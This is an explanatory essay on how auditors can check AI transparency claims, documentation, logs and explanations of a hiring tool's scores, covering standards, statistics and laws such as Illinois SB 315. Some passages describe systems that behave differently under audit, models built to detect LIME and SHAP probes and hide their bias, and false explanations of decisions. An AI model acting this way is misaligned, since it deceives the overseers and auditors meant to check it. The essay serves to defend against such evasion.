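Singapore's new transparency guidelines for chatbots fall between a label and an explanation. They were published on 20 July 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), and are voluntary. Companies that follow them publish an "info card" for each chatbot that outsiders use. The card should cover what the chatbot can do, how reliable and safe it is, what happens to users' data and how to report a problem. The guidelines would apply to the ranking tool if a generative chatbot asked applicants the questions.

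IMDA, the authority behind the guidelines, wants at least one "substantive disclosure" in each of these areas, meaning a concrete statement that users can act on. A warning that the chatbot makes factual errors and that users should check its answers before important decisions would qualify, but "we take safety seriously" would not. Auditors can compare a doubtful sentence with these two examples, but they might still disagree about sentences that fall in between, such as "our chatbot has been extensively tested for fairness".

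Other parts of the guidelines are less open to dispute. At first use, the chatbot should show a safety statement and a link to the card, and the card should remain easy to reach afterwards. IMDA also recommends language at roughly secondary school level and mentions the Flesch-Kincaid index, which estimates reading difficulty from word and sentence length. Software can calculate the index quickly, but it doesn't measure accuracy, so an explanation such as "Your score was low because you lack a certificate" gets the same result whether or not it is true.

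### How often two auditors agree

A test that depends on judgement is reliable only if different assessors usually reach the same verdict. For example, if two auditors separately judge whether 100 hiring tools meet a requirement to give applicants a clear explanation, they should agree on most of the tools.

| | B passes the tool | B fails the tool | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes the tool | 60 | 15 | 75 |
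| A fails the tool | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

A and B agree on 75 of the 100 tools, but they would often agree even if they gave their verdicts at random, because both pass most tools. A passes 75 per cent and B passes 70 per cent, so by chance both would pass 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5 per cent of the tools and both would fail 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5 per cent. They would therefore agree on 60 per cent of the tools by chance alone.

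Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. It divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.60) ÷ (1 − 0.60) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the widely used scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, values from 0.21 to 0.40 count as "fair", which seems generous for a conformance test. A passed half of the 30 tools that B failed. A maker whose tool fails with B would therefore have a good reason to try A, with an even chance of passing.

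When nearly every tool passes, kappa can be low even if two auditors almost always agree. Suppose that, out of 100 tools, both auditors pass 90, and each fails five that the other passes. They agree on 90 per cent of the tools, but chance agreement is 90.5 per cent, so kappa is slightly below zero. The low value shows that auditors using the test don't agree on which tools should fail, though it can seem unfair given how often they agree overall. It is best to publish the full table of their verdicts along with kappa.

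High agreement between auditors doesn't make a test valid. If two auditors only count rejection letters, they will agree almost perfectly, but neither will notice if the letters are false.

Website accessibility shows that even a standard meant to be testable can be hard to test reliably. The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG) 2.0 set out success criteria for making pages usable by people with disabilities. At least 80 per cent of knowledgeable evaluators were expected to agree on whether a page met a criterion. Giorgio Brajnik, Yeliz Yesilada and Simon Harper tested this assumption in *Testability and Validity of WCAG 2.0* (2010), asking 22 experts and 27 non-experts to evaluate four fairly complex web pages. About half the criteria fell short of 80 per cent agreement. The experts overlooked 32 per cent of the true problems, and 20 per cent of the problems they reported were false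 alarms. The non-experts overlooked 49 per cent, and 42 per cent of the problems they reported were false alarms.

The study is old and used only four pages, but accessibility evaluators had some advantages over AI auditors. They had a detailed standard with published techniques, and they could see everything they were evaluating on the screen. Some WCAG criteria are also as exact as the Chinese label rules, such as the one requiring a contrast of at least 4.5 to 1 between ordinary text and its background. Others require judgement, such as the one requiring an image's text description to serve the same purpose as the image. Deciding whether an AI system is "sufficiently transparent" is much more like judging an image description than measuring contrast.

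Before asking others to rely on a transparency test, its publisher could have ten auditors apply it to the same 30 systems, then rewrite the items on which they disagree. For example, "The letter gives a clear explanation" might become "The letter names at least two items from the application that lowered the score". This would probably increase agreement, but it would leave out part of what "clear" meant.

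### Language models as assessors

Software could make assessments cheaper and more consistent. The European Commission's impact assessment for the AI Act estimated that reviewing the documentation of an AI safety component would take 1 to 2.5 days and cost €3,000 to €7,500. *Compliance Cards* (Marino, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2024) cites this estimate in support of automation. In the first version of its system, providers and their suppliers fill in structured forms about the AI system, its models and its datasets. A program then applies if-then rules, which require no judgement, to predict whether the whole complies with the Act.

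Two auditors who run this program on the same forms will always get the same answer, but people may fill in the forms differently. If the maker of the ranking tool enters "yes" for a measure that helps users interpret the output, the program cannot detect that the measure produces false reasons.

A language model can read ordinary documentation instead of forms. Sovrano, Hine and colleagues (*Simplifying software compliance*, 2025) tested this on two open-source systems in high-risk areas, one for assessing credit and one for estimating medical expenses. They turned the Act's documentation requirements into a list of questions, wrote draft documentation for both systems and asked three independent legal experts to evaluate it. They compared the experts' judgements with the results of two automated methods.

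One method gave ChatGPT the documentation, in pieces if necessary, and asked for a score from 1 to 5 on each question, with a short explanation. If the documentation was split, the highest score counted. The other method, a tool called DoXpert, searched the documentation for passages that answered a question. It used ChatGPT only to paraphrase those passages, which was meant to reduce invented answers.

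ChatGPT alone performed poorly, especially on longer documents, and sometimes invented information. DoXpert's scores had a moderate, statistically significant correlation with the experts' judgements. That is encouraging, but scores can correlate without matching. If a tool scored every document one point higher than the experts did, its scores would correlate perfectly with theirs, but with a pass mark of 4 it would pass every document they had given a 3.

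The 2025 study used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date. Current models can handle much longer documents, so the study's error rates are a poor guide to how they would perform. Counting only the highest score could still cause problems with a better model. If one chapter clearly explains how the ranking tool chooses its reasons and another contradicts that explanation, the clear chapter alone determines the score.

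AIReg-Bench, a benchmark from October 2025, makes it easier to compare newer models on this task. It contains 120 excerpts of technical documentation for plausible but fictional AI systems. A language model wrote the excerpts, and legal experts judged whether each system complied with particular articles of the AI Act. The benchmark can measure how closely a model's reading of a document matches a lawyer's, but not whether the model would notice that a document misdescribes a real system, since all the systems are fictional.

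Sovrano and colleagues prompted ChatGPT to consider completeness, clarity and legal implications, and the same limit applies to their prompt. In the maker's guide for recruiters, the false sentence about the rejection letters is complete, clear and legally relevant, so it could easily score a 5.

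## How can an auditor check that the documentation is true?

An auditor won't find the false sentence in the guide for recruiters by reading the guide more carefully. She has to compare it with the tool. Suppose the documentation of the ranking tool, including the file that Annex IV of the AI Act requires, contains 300 separate statements of fact. She can't give them all equal attention, but she could work in seven steps:

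1. Fix the version under audit and confirm that it is the one in service.
2. Split the documentation into single claims.
3. Sort the claims into those she can test again, those she can trace to records, and those that rest on someone's word.
4. Draw a random sample and add the claims that matter most.
5. Repeat the tests in the sample on fresh data.
6. Rebuild one past decision from the logs.
7. Reconcile the description of the training data with the data.

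### Finding the right version

An accurate description of a system can become wrong even if the underlying model stays the same, because a new filter, a different standing instruction to the model or a changed rule for routing requests can alter how the system behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem configuration drift. In the ranking tool, a new rule for incomplete CVs might change hundreds of scores without changing the model's version number.

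To check that the model she received matches the one on the live server, the auditor can compare their hashes. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file, and it almost certainly changes if anyone changes the file. She can check the settings the same way. She can also send twenty prepared applications through the employer's ordinary account and through her own copy, and compare the scores. This guards against a tool that behaves well only during audits. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Volkswagen, whose cars ran software that behaved differently during emissions tests.

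The maker can simplify this step by keeping old versions of its documentation. In *TechOps*, Lucaj, Loosley and colleagues (2025) offer free documentation templates for the AI Act, with separate, cross-referenced files for data, models and applications. They recommend leaving each completed version unaltered so that people can reconstruct past results. They filled in the templates for a dataset of skin tones, a model that finds human silhouettes in photos and a safety system for building sites.

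### Turning sentences into claims

A claim such as "The tool is 92 per cent accurate" is hard to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a claim about robustness (how well a system copes with changed conditions) needs an object, a condition and an acceptance criterion. The same applies to accuracy. A testable version might be "On applications for warehouse jobs, version 3.2 agrees with a panel of recruiters about whom to interview in at least 92 per cent of cases." If the maker can't supply the missing parts, the auditor can report that the claim is untestable.

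| Kind of claim | Example | How the auditor checks it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can be tested again | "Accuracy is 92 per cent" | She runs a new test | Her test cases may be unusual |
| Can be traced to records | "A recruiter opens every rejected application" | She compares the rejections with the access log | The recruiter may open a file without reading it |
| Rests on someone's word | "We tried a simpler model and found it less fair" | She questions several employees separately and looks for dated notes | The employees may share a mistaken memory |

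A maker that keeps few records will have more claims in the last row, so the auditor should report how many claims fall into each group. If 200 of the 300 rest on someone's word, a buyer ought to know that, however convincing the employees sounded.

### How many claims to check

Suppose 5 per cent of the claims are false. Each randomly chosen claim then has a 0.95 chance of being true, and the chance that 59 of them are all true is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5 per cent. An auditor who checks 59 randomly chosen claims therefore has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false claim. If the file has only 300 claims, checking about 54 is enough, because she never draws the same claim twice.

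If all 59 claims are true, she can conclude that the share of false claims in the file is probably below 5 per cent. The file could still contain a dozen false claims, including the sentence about the rejection letters, which had only a 20 per cent chance of being sampled. She should therefore also check every claim that applicants or recruiters rely on, in addition to the random sample.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor recognises every false claim she checks. If she misses half of them, her chance of catching at least one falls from 95 to about 78 per cent.

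### Repeating the accuracy test

To test the 92 per cent figure, the auditor collects 400 applications that arrived after the maker finished version 3.2, so the maker can't have used them in training. A panel of recruiters judges them without seeing the tool's scores. The tool's results match the panel's judgements on 354 of them, or 88.5 per cent.

Even a tool that is right 92 per cent of the time would rarely get exactly 92 per cent of 400 cases right. The standard error indicates how much the result typically varies by chance:

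Standard error = √(0.92 × 0.08 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.0136, or 1.36 percentage points

The auditor's result is 3.5 points below the claim, or about 2.6 standard errors. If the claim were true, fewer than one in a hundred such tests would give a result this low, so she has good grounds for rejecting it. Her own figure is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 85.4 to 91.6 per cent.

If the maker wrote only that the tool scored 92 per cent in a test of 1,000 applications, the statement may be true. That test was also subject to chance variation, and allowing for it reduces the gap between the maker's result and the auditor's to about two standard errors. The auditor would then have weaker evidence of a real difference and might plan a larger second test.

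A low result doesn't show that the maker lied. The mix of applicants may have changed, or the auditor's panel may be stricter than the maker's. The maker may also have tested the tool on applications it had used for training, which the auditor can check when she examines the data.

### Rebuilding one decision

Next, the auditor picks a past decision herself, such as the shift supervisor applicant's score of 41. She loads the model version and settings in use that day, enters the application and compares the result with the logged score. If she gets 41, or a score within the stated tolerance, the log is consistent with the archived model in this case. If she gets 58, someone may have updated the model without changing its version number, or the logged application may differ from the original. She then checks the rest of the audit trail, including when the letter went out and whether a recruiter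 opened the file.

A new international standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, should make it easier for auditors to check documentation. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that the standard reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026, and VDE notes that the European draft on logging for the AI Act refers to it. The earlier draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), requires logging functions to represent events accurately. It describes a typical log entry as combining elements such as the time, the component that created the entry, the type of event, and data such as the input and output.

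Under the 2025 draft, the maker uses risk to decide which events to log. The technical documentation must, where applicable, explain and justify that choice, the precision of the timestamps and any limits the maker set for privacy or storage reasons. It must also specify what happens when the log's memory is full. These explanations give the auditor more claims to check. For example, if the maker decided that updates to the scoring model were not relevant events, the auditor can read its reasons and object to them.

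The auditor can rebuild the score to learn which model produced it, but needs a different test to learn whether the employment gap or the missing certificate lowered it.

### Comparing the training data with its description

Suppose the file describes the training data as 48,000 applications to twelve employers, with all names removed. The auditor counts the applications, sorts them by employer and searches for names. She may find that 40,000 of the applications went to a single employer. The description would then be accurate but misleading about how varied the data is.

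The auditor also checks whether the training data contain any of the maker's test cases. If 30 per cent of the test cases appear there, and the tool gets all of those right but only 88.5 per cent of the others, it scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.885 ≈ 92 per cent overall. That overlap would explain the whole difference between the maker's test result and hers.

An honest developer can describe a dataset as harmless when it isn't, because developers don't always know what their data contains. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) cites researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked.

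### What each kind of access allows

Few auditors get everything they need for all seven steps.

| The auditor can use | What she can check | What she can't find out from it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the maker's statements are consistent | Whether they are true of the tool |
| Queries | How the tool scores applications that she submits | What the training data contained |
| Logs | How the tool treated real applicants | Events that the maker didn't log |
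| Training data | Its size, origin and overlap with the test cases | Whether the tool works well |
| Weights (the model's internal numbers) | Whether two copies are identical; how the model computes a score | Why the developers built it this way |
| Staff | Who made which decision, and why | Anything they have forgotten or wish to hide |

Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, which only lets an auditor query the model. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so she can easily miss rare failures. She also can't study a filter separately from the model behind it. And a developer that knows the test cases can correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault. White-box access adds the weights and lets her examine and retrain the model, while outside-the-box access gives her information such as documentation, code, data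 and internal test results.

In mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), an auditor who works with companies and regulators rejected all this. She thinks an audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and whoever fixes the problem should find the cause. She also uses all the historical data she can get to see how a system treated actual people, rather than relying on invented inputs.

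She is largely right about claims about results, such as the 92 per cent, which the auditor could disprove without seeing the model's weights. But she has more than query access, because her historical data comes from the companies that use the algorithms or from regulators that can demand it. Documentation also contains claims about how a developer built a system. An auditor can submit the same CV under two names to learn whether the tool reacts to names, but queries cannot show whether the developer removed names from the training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating queries as the minimum for any audit because they provide evidence about the particular system rather than its paperwork.

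Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. Someone could leak the weights or trade secrets, and people could misuse a powerful model after a leak. The maker of the ranking tool also holds thousands of CVs containing personal information. Casper and colleagues acknowledge the risk of leaks but consider it manageable. Auditors could run their analyses on the developer's servers with no way to copy the weights, or work in a secure room on its premises, much as international inspectors do at nuclear plants. Contracts can bind them to secrecy, as in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because rivals regularly try to recruit those employees.

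### Proving a result without showing the model

Cryptography may remove part of the conflict. With a zero-knowledge proof, one party can convince another that a calculation is correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. The maker of the ranking tool would first give the auditor a hash of its model. For any application, it could then supply the score and a proof of the statement

C(x, w) = y

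where C is the calculation, x the application, w the secret weights and y the score. If the proof is valid, the auditor knows that the model behind the hash gives this score to this application. She never sees the weights, and if the maker changes the model, its new proofs no longer match the hash.

Scaramuzza and colleagues built a framework for producing such proofs as part of an audit. On a desktop-class computer, a proof for a small network with 7,800 parameters, trained on credit data, took about 0.7 seconds to produce and 0.15 seconds to check. Proofs for image models with up to 3.5 million parameters took about eight seconds. That is fast enough for an auditor to check a few hundred scores. But producing a proof takes several orders of magnitude longer than running the model, and a large language model that writes rejection letters would require much more computation.

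The auditor still has to trust several things. The proof covers a version of the model with rounded numbers, and the rounding can introduce a relative error of up to 0.1 per cent. This would rarely matter, but it could swap the twentieth and twenty-first applicants if their scores were almost equal. With some types of proof, the auditor must also trust that the people who set up the system destroyed certain secret numbers.

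The largest gap is that the maker could produce proofs for the audited model but use a different one to score real applicants. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and suggest closing it with special hardware that attests which program is running, or with a tamper-evident record of every input and output. Even then, proving that version 3.2 gave the woman applying to be a supervisor a 41 wouldn't show that she deserved that score.

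### Evidence from the development process

Another proposal is to have software write part of the documentation while the developers train the model. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) adapts to AI a format called OSCAL, which the American standards institute NIST created for cybersecurity. A compliance officer writes each rule as a measure with a threshold, such as "the interview rate for women must be at least 80 per cent of the rate for men". During training, the software calculates the measure, records whether the model passed and stores hashes of the data and the weights. It can also stop training if a check fails.

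This would give the auditor much of what she needs for the first and last steps of her procedure. Nobody has to remember to update a document, and she can recalculate the hashes. The format also has a field where the compliance officer must justify the threshold.

An auditor should also check the figures behind a reported "pass". In the published example, Cilla Ugarte and colleagues ran five checks on a credit scoring model trained on 1,000 cases. The age check failed, with a ratio of 0.286 against a minimum of 0.50. The gender check passed, with a ratio of 0.818 against a minimum of 0.80, but the breakdown by gender gives a ratio of 0.787, which would have failed. The two gender figures may come from different calculations, and an auditor would have to find out which one the rule requires.

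The auditor must also trust the maker, which chooses the checks and controls the computer. The maker could train the model ten times and file the evidence from the best run. A hash shows that nobody has changed a dataset since the software recorded it, but the dataset may have been wrong from the start. The lead researcher works for Venturalítica, the company behind the software, so a trial by independent auditors would be useful.

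### What trials have found

Trials of complete outside assessments are still rare. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) developed a method that combines a table for grading the system against good practice, a report template, and interviews with everyone from managers to the people the system affects. They call this "assurance" rather than "audit" because they also examine how people built the system and recommend improvements while the work is still going on.

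The researchers tried the method on two real systems: a program that labels business documents at a large company and a tool that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts. The method worked in both organisations and uncovered problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that timing matters. But the researchers were testing their own method, and the experts could judge only how useful it seemed. A stronger trial would have two outside teams assess the same system separately and compare the false claims they find.

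Brundage and colleagues count a review by the evaluation organisation METR among the first real audits at the companies that build the most capable models. METR examined Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. According to Brundage and colleagues, most other outside assessments are voluntary, take place under confidential contracts and cover a system at a single point in time, and companies often update their systems afterwards without inviting the assessors back.

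### Audits of frontier developers

Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors use non-public information to verify AI companies' safety and security claims. They define four levels of assurance, which indicate how far a reader can rely on the result. At the first level, which corresponds to the best current practice, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them. The second level gives auditors more access and a broader look at the company, and they recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

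They also want a finding to expire once any condition it depends on no longer holds. An auditor would list those conditions. For the ranking tool, the finding that accuracy is about 88.5 per cent could hold until the maker changes the scoring model or its settings.

Illinois has gone furthest in making such audits compulsory. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law in July 2026, requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. A large frontier developer is a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the comparable laws in California and New York don't require an audit.

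Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. Skadden describes an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general, while DLA Piper (2026) limits the audit to the section on frontier AI frameworks. The statute supports DLA Piper's reading because it requires an audit of compliance with "this Section", which is Section 10.

| Duty in Section 10 | What the auditor must establish |
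|---|---|
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it | Whether staff did what the framework describes |
| Review the framework every year and explain important changes publicly | Whether the reviews took place and the explanations appeared on time |
| Publish a transparency report with each new frontier model | Whether it appeared by the release date and summarises the risk assessments |
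| Send the state summaries of risks from the company's internal use of its models | Whether they went out every three months or on the agreed schedule |
| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework | Whether the company's statements match its internal evidence |

The framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to serious incidents, and the auditor has to check whether staff follow that description. The audit doesn't have to cover the duty to report these incidents to the state within 72 hours, because that duty is in Section 15.

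The last row of the table makes truth part of the audit, with an exception for statements that the company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A developer that wrongly reports a safety test as passed may therefore have complied with the law if its mistake was reasonable. The false sentence about the rejection letters might be excusable under such a rule, although it would breach the AI Act's requirement that instructions be correct. (The Illinois law doesn't apply to hiring tools of this kind.)

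Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work. Whether the law achieves this depends largely on how auditors use their powers. The developer must give them all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it may make them read these on its premises and restrict note-taking. Section 10 doesn't explicitly require auditors to test a model. An auditor could argue that she can't judge a statement about a model's dangerous abilities without testing the model, and a developer could reply that its own test records are enough.

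The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any important deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The report must describe the auditor's methods and the kind of information she reviewed, so outsiders will be able to see whether she tested a model or only read about it, unless the developer redacts that part.

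## How can an auditor check that an explanation matches the system?

To find out whether the missing first-aid certificate really explains the would-be supervisor's score of 41, the auditor has to measure the fidelity of the rejection letter. Her method depends on the kind of explanation the maker supplies.

### What an explanation can consist of

SHAP is the best-known method of feature attribution, which divides a score among the inputs. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), and AI Verify's toolkit uses it. SHAP uses a formula from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The software starts from a reference applicant, changes the features one at a time to match the real applicant's, and records how each change affects the score. Because the order of the changes can alter these effects, the software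 averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

Suppose the reference applicant has ten years' experience and no career gap, while the would-be supervisor has six years' experience and a two-year gap. The tool gives these scores:

| | Ten years' experience | Six years' experience |
|---|---|---|
| No gap | 65 | 61 |
| Two-year gap | 49 | 41 |

If the gap changes first, it lowers the score by 16 points, and the shorter experience then lowers it by 8. If the experience changes first, it takes off 4 points and the gap takes off 20. On average, the gap lowers the score by 18 points and the experience by 6, which add up to the 24-point difference between the two applicants. The certificate has no effect on the score, contrary to the letter. With 20 features, there are more than two quintillion orders in which to change them, so the software usually has to approximate the averages.

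LIME, introduced in *"Why Should I Trust You?"* by Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin (2016), makes many altered copies of one application and has the tool score them. It then fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula is a surrogate that approximates the tool's scores only for applications similar to the original. A global surrogate, such as a short decision tree, approximates the tool's scores for all applicants.

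A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to a different result, such as "Without the gap, you would have scored 61." This is the easiest kind to check, because the auditor can submit the changed application. But several counterfactuals can be true, and the maker chooses which one to send. If fifteen years' experience would also have got the applicant through, the maker could mention only that in the letter and leave out that the tool penalises gaps.

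A language model can also explain a score in its own words, either by reasoning in writing before it gives the score or by justifying the score afterwards. Fluent writing is not evidence that the explanation matches how the model produced the score.

### Why 95 per cent can be a bad result

For a tool f and a surrogate g, the simplest measure of fidelity is how often they agree:

Surrogate fidelity = number of applications for which g(x) = f(x) ÷ number of applications tested

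Suppose a larger employer sets a pass mark of 50 instead of interviewing the top twenty. The tool rejects 400 of the 1,000 applicants, 50 of them only because of a career gap. The maker's surrogate leaves out career gaps but gives the same result as the tool for the other 950 applicants.

| Applicants | Number | Surrogate agrees | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 950 | 95% |
| Rejected | 400 | 350 | 87.5% |
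| With a gap of a year or more | 80 | 30 | 37.5% |
| Rejected only because of a gap | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The maker can truthfully report 95 per cent fidelity even though the explanation is wrong for each of those 50 applicants. The surrogate would have let them through, so no reason taken from it can be why the tool rejected them. An auditor should therefore ask for the fidelity among rejected applicants and in any group she has reason to worry about. Even a surrogate that rejects everyone can have high overall fidelity. At the employer that interviews only 20 of 1,000 applicants, such a surrogate would agree with the tool 98 per cent of the time.

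Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, propose a measure that is harder to flatter. For each applicant x, they define a local loss L(x), the share of similar applicants for whom the explanation predicts a different decision from the tool's. They then choose a limit γ and count the applicants who reach it:

Explainability loss = share of applicants for whom L(x) ≥ γ

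If 50 of 1,000 explanations are wrong for all similar applicants and the other 950 are perfect, the average local loss is 5 per cent. The average is also 5 per cent if every explanation is wrong for one similar applicant in twenty, which is much less serious. With γ at 10 per cent, the explainability loss is 5 per cent in the first case and zero in the second.

The other common measure changes the features that the explanation names and records what happens to the score:

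Effect of the named features = f(x with the named features changed) − f(x)

When the auditor adds a first-aid certificate to the would-be supervisor's application, the score stays at 41. When she closes the gap, the score rises by 20. The features named in a faithful letter should change the score clearly more than the same number of features picked at random.

For images and text, researchers usually delete features instead of changing them, but a photo with holes in it is unlike anything the model saw in training, so the output may change simply because the input is odd. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore retrained image models after removing the pixels that each method had marked as important. Several popular methods identified important pixels no better than random selection did. Similarly, an auditor testing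 the effect of the two-year gap in a CV would do better to fill it with an ordinary job than to blank out the employment history, because a CV with no history is not the same as a CV without a gap.

### Replacing the model with random numbers

An explanation can look convincing without reflecting how the model works. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes a test for this. The researchers replaced the parameters of trained image models with random numbers, layer by layer, which erased what the models had learned. A map of the pixels that mattered to the model's output should then change completely. With some methods the map hardly changed, because those methods mostly traced the edges of objects.

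The auditor could generate letters for 100 rejected applicants, then have the maker load random parameters into a copy of the scoring model. The auditor would use that copy to generate letters for the same people again, whatever their new scores. If 97 letters still give the same reasons, the reasons don't come from the model. This test would quickly expose the ranking tool, in which a separate component picks reasons from a list of plausible ones. The auditor wouldn't need to see the original parameters.

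Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) showed in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that uninformative maps can easily score well. A program that picked its reasons at random would pass too, because its letters would change every time. The auditor should therefore also run the unaltered tool twice and check that the letters stay the same.

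### Planting a cause

An explanation is hard to grade when nobody knows the right answer, but an auditor can sometimes set up a test where the answer is known. In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and his co-authors trained a model on photos in which the wolves stood in snow and the huskies didn't, and LIME correctly highlighted the snow. The maker of the ranking tool could likewise train a copy that deducts 20 points from anyone whose postcode ends in 7. The auditor would then count how many of the letters to those people mention the postcode.

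The wolf experiment was a fairly easy test because people can see snow. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested explanation methods for users who don't know what to look for. The methods did badly, particularly with cues that are hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to a cue that the model did not use. An auditor therefore also needs to test some copies of the tool with no planted cause and count the false alarms.

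Planted causes may also be easier to find than natural ones. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied naturally occurring oddities in language models. Its software looks for unexpected behaviour, edits the prompt and samples new answers to see which edits matter. In one case, a model asked to explain a short program gave the wrong range for a random number in 26 of 30 answers. The names of two parameters, "max" and "min", caused most of these errors. When the software renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30 answers.

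Karvonen and colleagues then gave another AI model tools that read the first model's internal activity, and asked it to predict which edits would change the first model's behaviour. They tried three such tools on two models. None improved the predictions, although similar tools had helped to uncover planted behaviours in earlier studies. The tools often detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. One tool explicitly stated the cause and effect for only 0.6 per cent of the edits that changed the behaviour.

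This is a problem for anyone who hopes to certify models by looking inside them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that it is less of a problem for an auditor with a working copy of the model, who can make the edit and look at the result. Their investigations cost about one to two dollars each.

### When two methods disagree

An auditor who checks one explanation method against a second will often get a different answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks, in which methods widely treated as interchangeable had median rank correlations below 0.5. A rank correlation of 1 means that two methods put the features in the same order.

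Two explanation methods can disagree because they measure different things. One may measure the effect of a tiny change in each input, while SHAP compares the whole application with a reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and make the same comparison. Disagreement suggests that something is wrong with a method only if all three match.

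A single method can also give different explanations of the same result. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, describes how strongly the choice of reference can shape an explanation. In the table of scores above, suppose the maker chooses a reference applicant who also has a two-year gap. The gap then contributes nothing to the would-be supervisor's result, and her shorter experience accounts for the entire drop from 49 to 41. The letter would omit the penalty that kept her out, even though the arithmetic is correct. The auditor should therefore require the maker to fix the reference before the audit and justify the choice.

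Explanation methods can also disagree when features interact, as *GRANITE* (2026) explains. In the example, the gap lowers the score by 16 points for an applicant with ten years' experience and by 20 for one with six. There is no single correct way to divide the extra 4 points between the gap and the experience, so methods may divide them differently.

Two different models can also reach the same decision for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared pairs of models that made identical predictions, across 20 datasets. In 76.8 per cent of the pairs, at least one of the three most important features differed, and in 8 per cent all three did. For some people in a census dataset, sex was among the top three features in a simple statistical model but not in one that combined many decision trees, so a fairness audit would have flagged only the simple model.

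This objection is more serious for surrogates than the missing 5 per cent. A surrogate must agree with the ranking tool's decisions to explain the tool, but it could agree on all 1,000 applicants and still reach those decisions in a different way.

### Reasons that an applicant can't disprove

The maker can also give false reasons on purpose, because many rules are compatible with any single decision. In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) imagine a nightclub doorman who turns people away because of their skin colour but gives them another reason, perhaps that they have the wrong shoes. Each visitor can confirm that he is wearing those shoes and was refused entry, but not that the shoes were the reason.

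Le Merrer and Trédan prove that a provider can always find a harmless rule that gives the same decision for one particular person, and present that rule as the explanation instead of the real one. If an applicant for a supervisor's job is told that she was refused an interview because she has no certificate, and she does lack one, she can't tell whether that was the real reason. Someone who collects several explanations could in theory find a contradiction between them, but Le Merrer and Trédan found that the chance of this was low in practical settings. Paired testing works better. An auditor submits pairs of applications that differ only in the suspect characteristic and compares the decisions, just as campaigners test doormen by sending pairs of visitors and seeing who gets in.

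A developer determined to hide a model's bias can fool even a respected explanation method. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) built deliberately biased models that could detect the artificial inputs LIME and SHAP generate and respond to them without bias. With data on criminal defendants, the models' decisions about real people depended on race, while the explanations could point to irrelevant features. An auditor has a better chance of detecting such bias with test cases that look genuine, such as real applications with one realistic detail changed.

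Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg show why rejected applicants can rarely test their explanations by pooling their letters. The group needs several people to whom the same explanation should apply, and in complex systems there may be hardly any. Suppose an explanation holds only for people in the same half of the range as the applicant on each of 20 unrelated features. On average, it would apply to about one person in a million (2²⁰). Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users can't audit such explanations, and that auditing them requires a third party with more access to the model. The auditor with her own copy of the tool can write similar applications herself.

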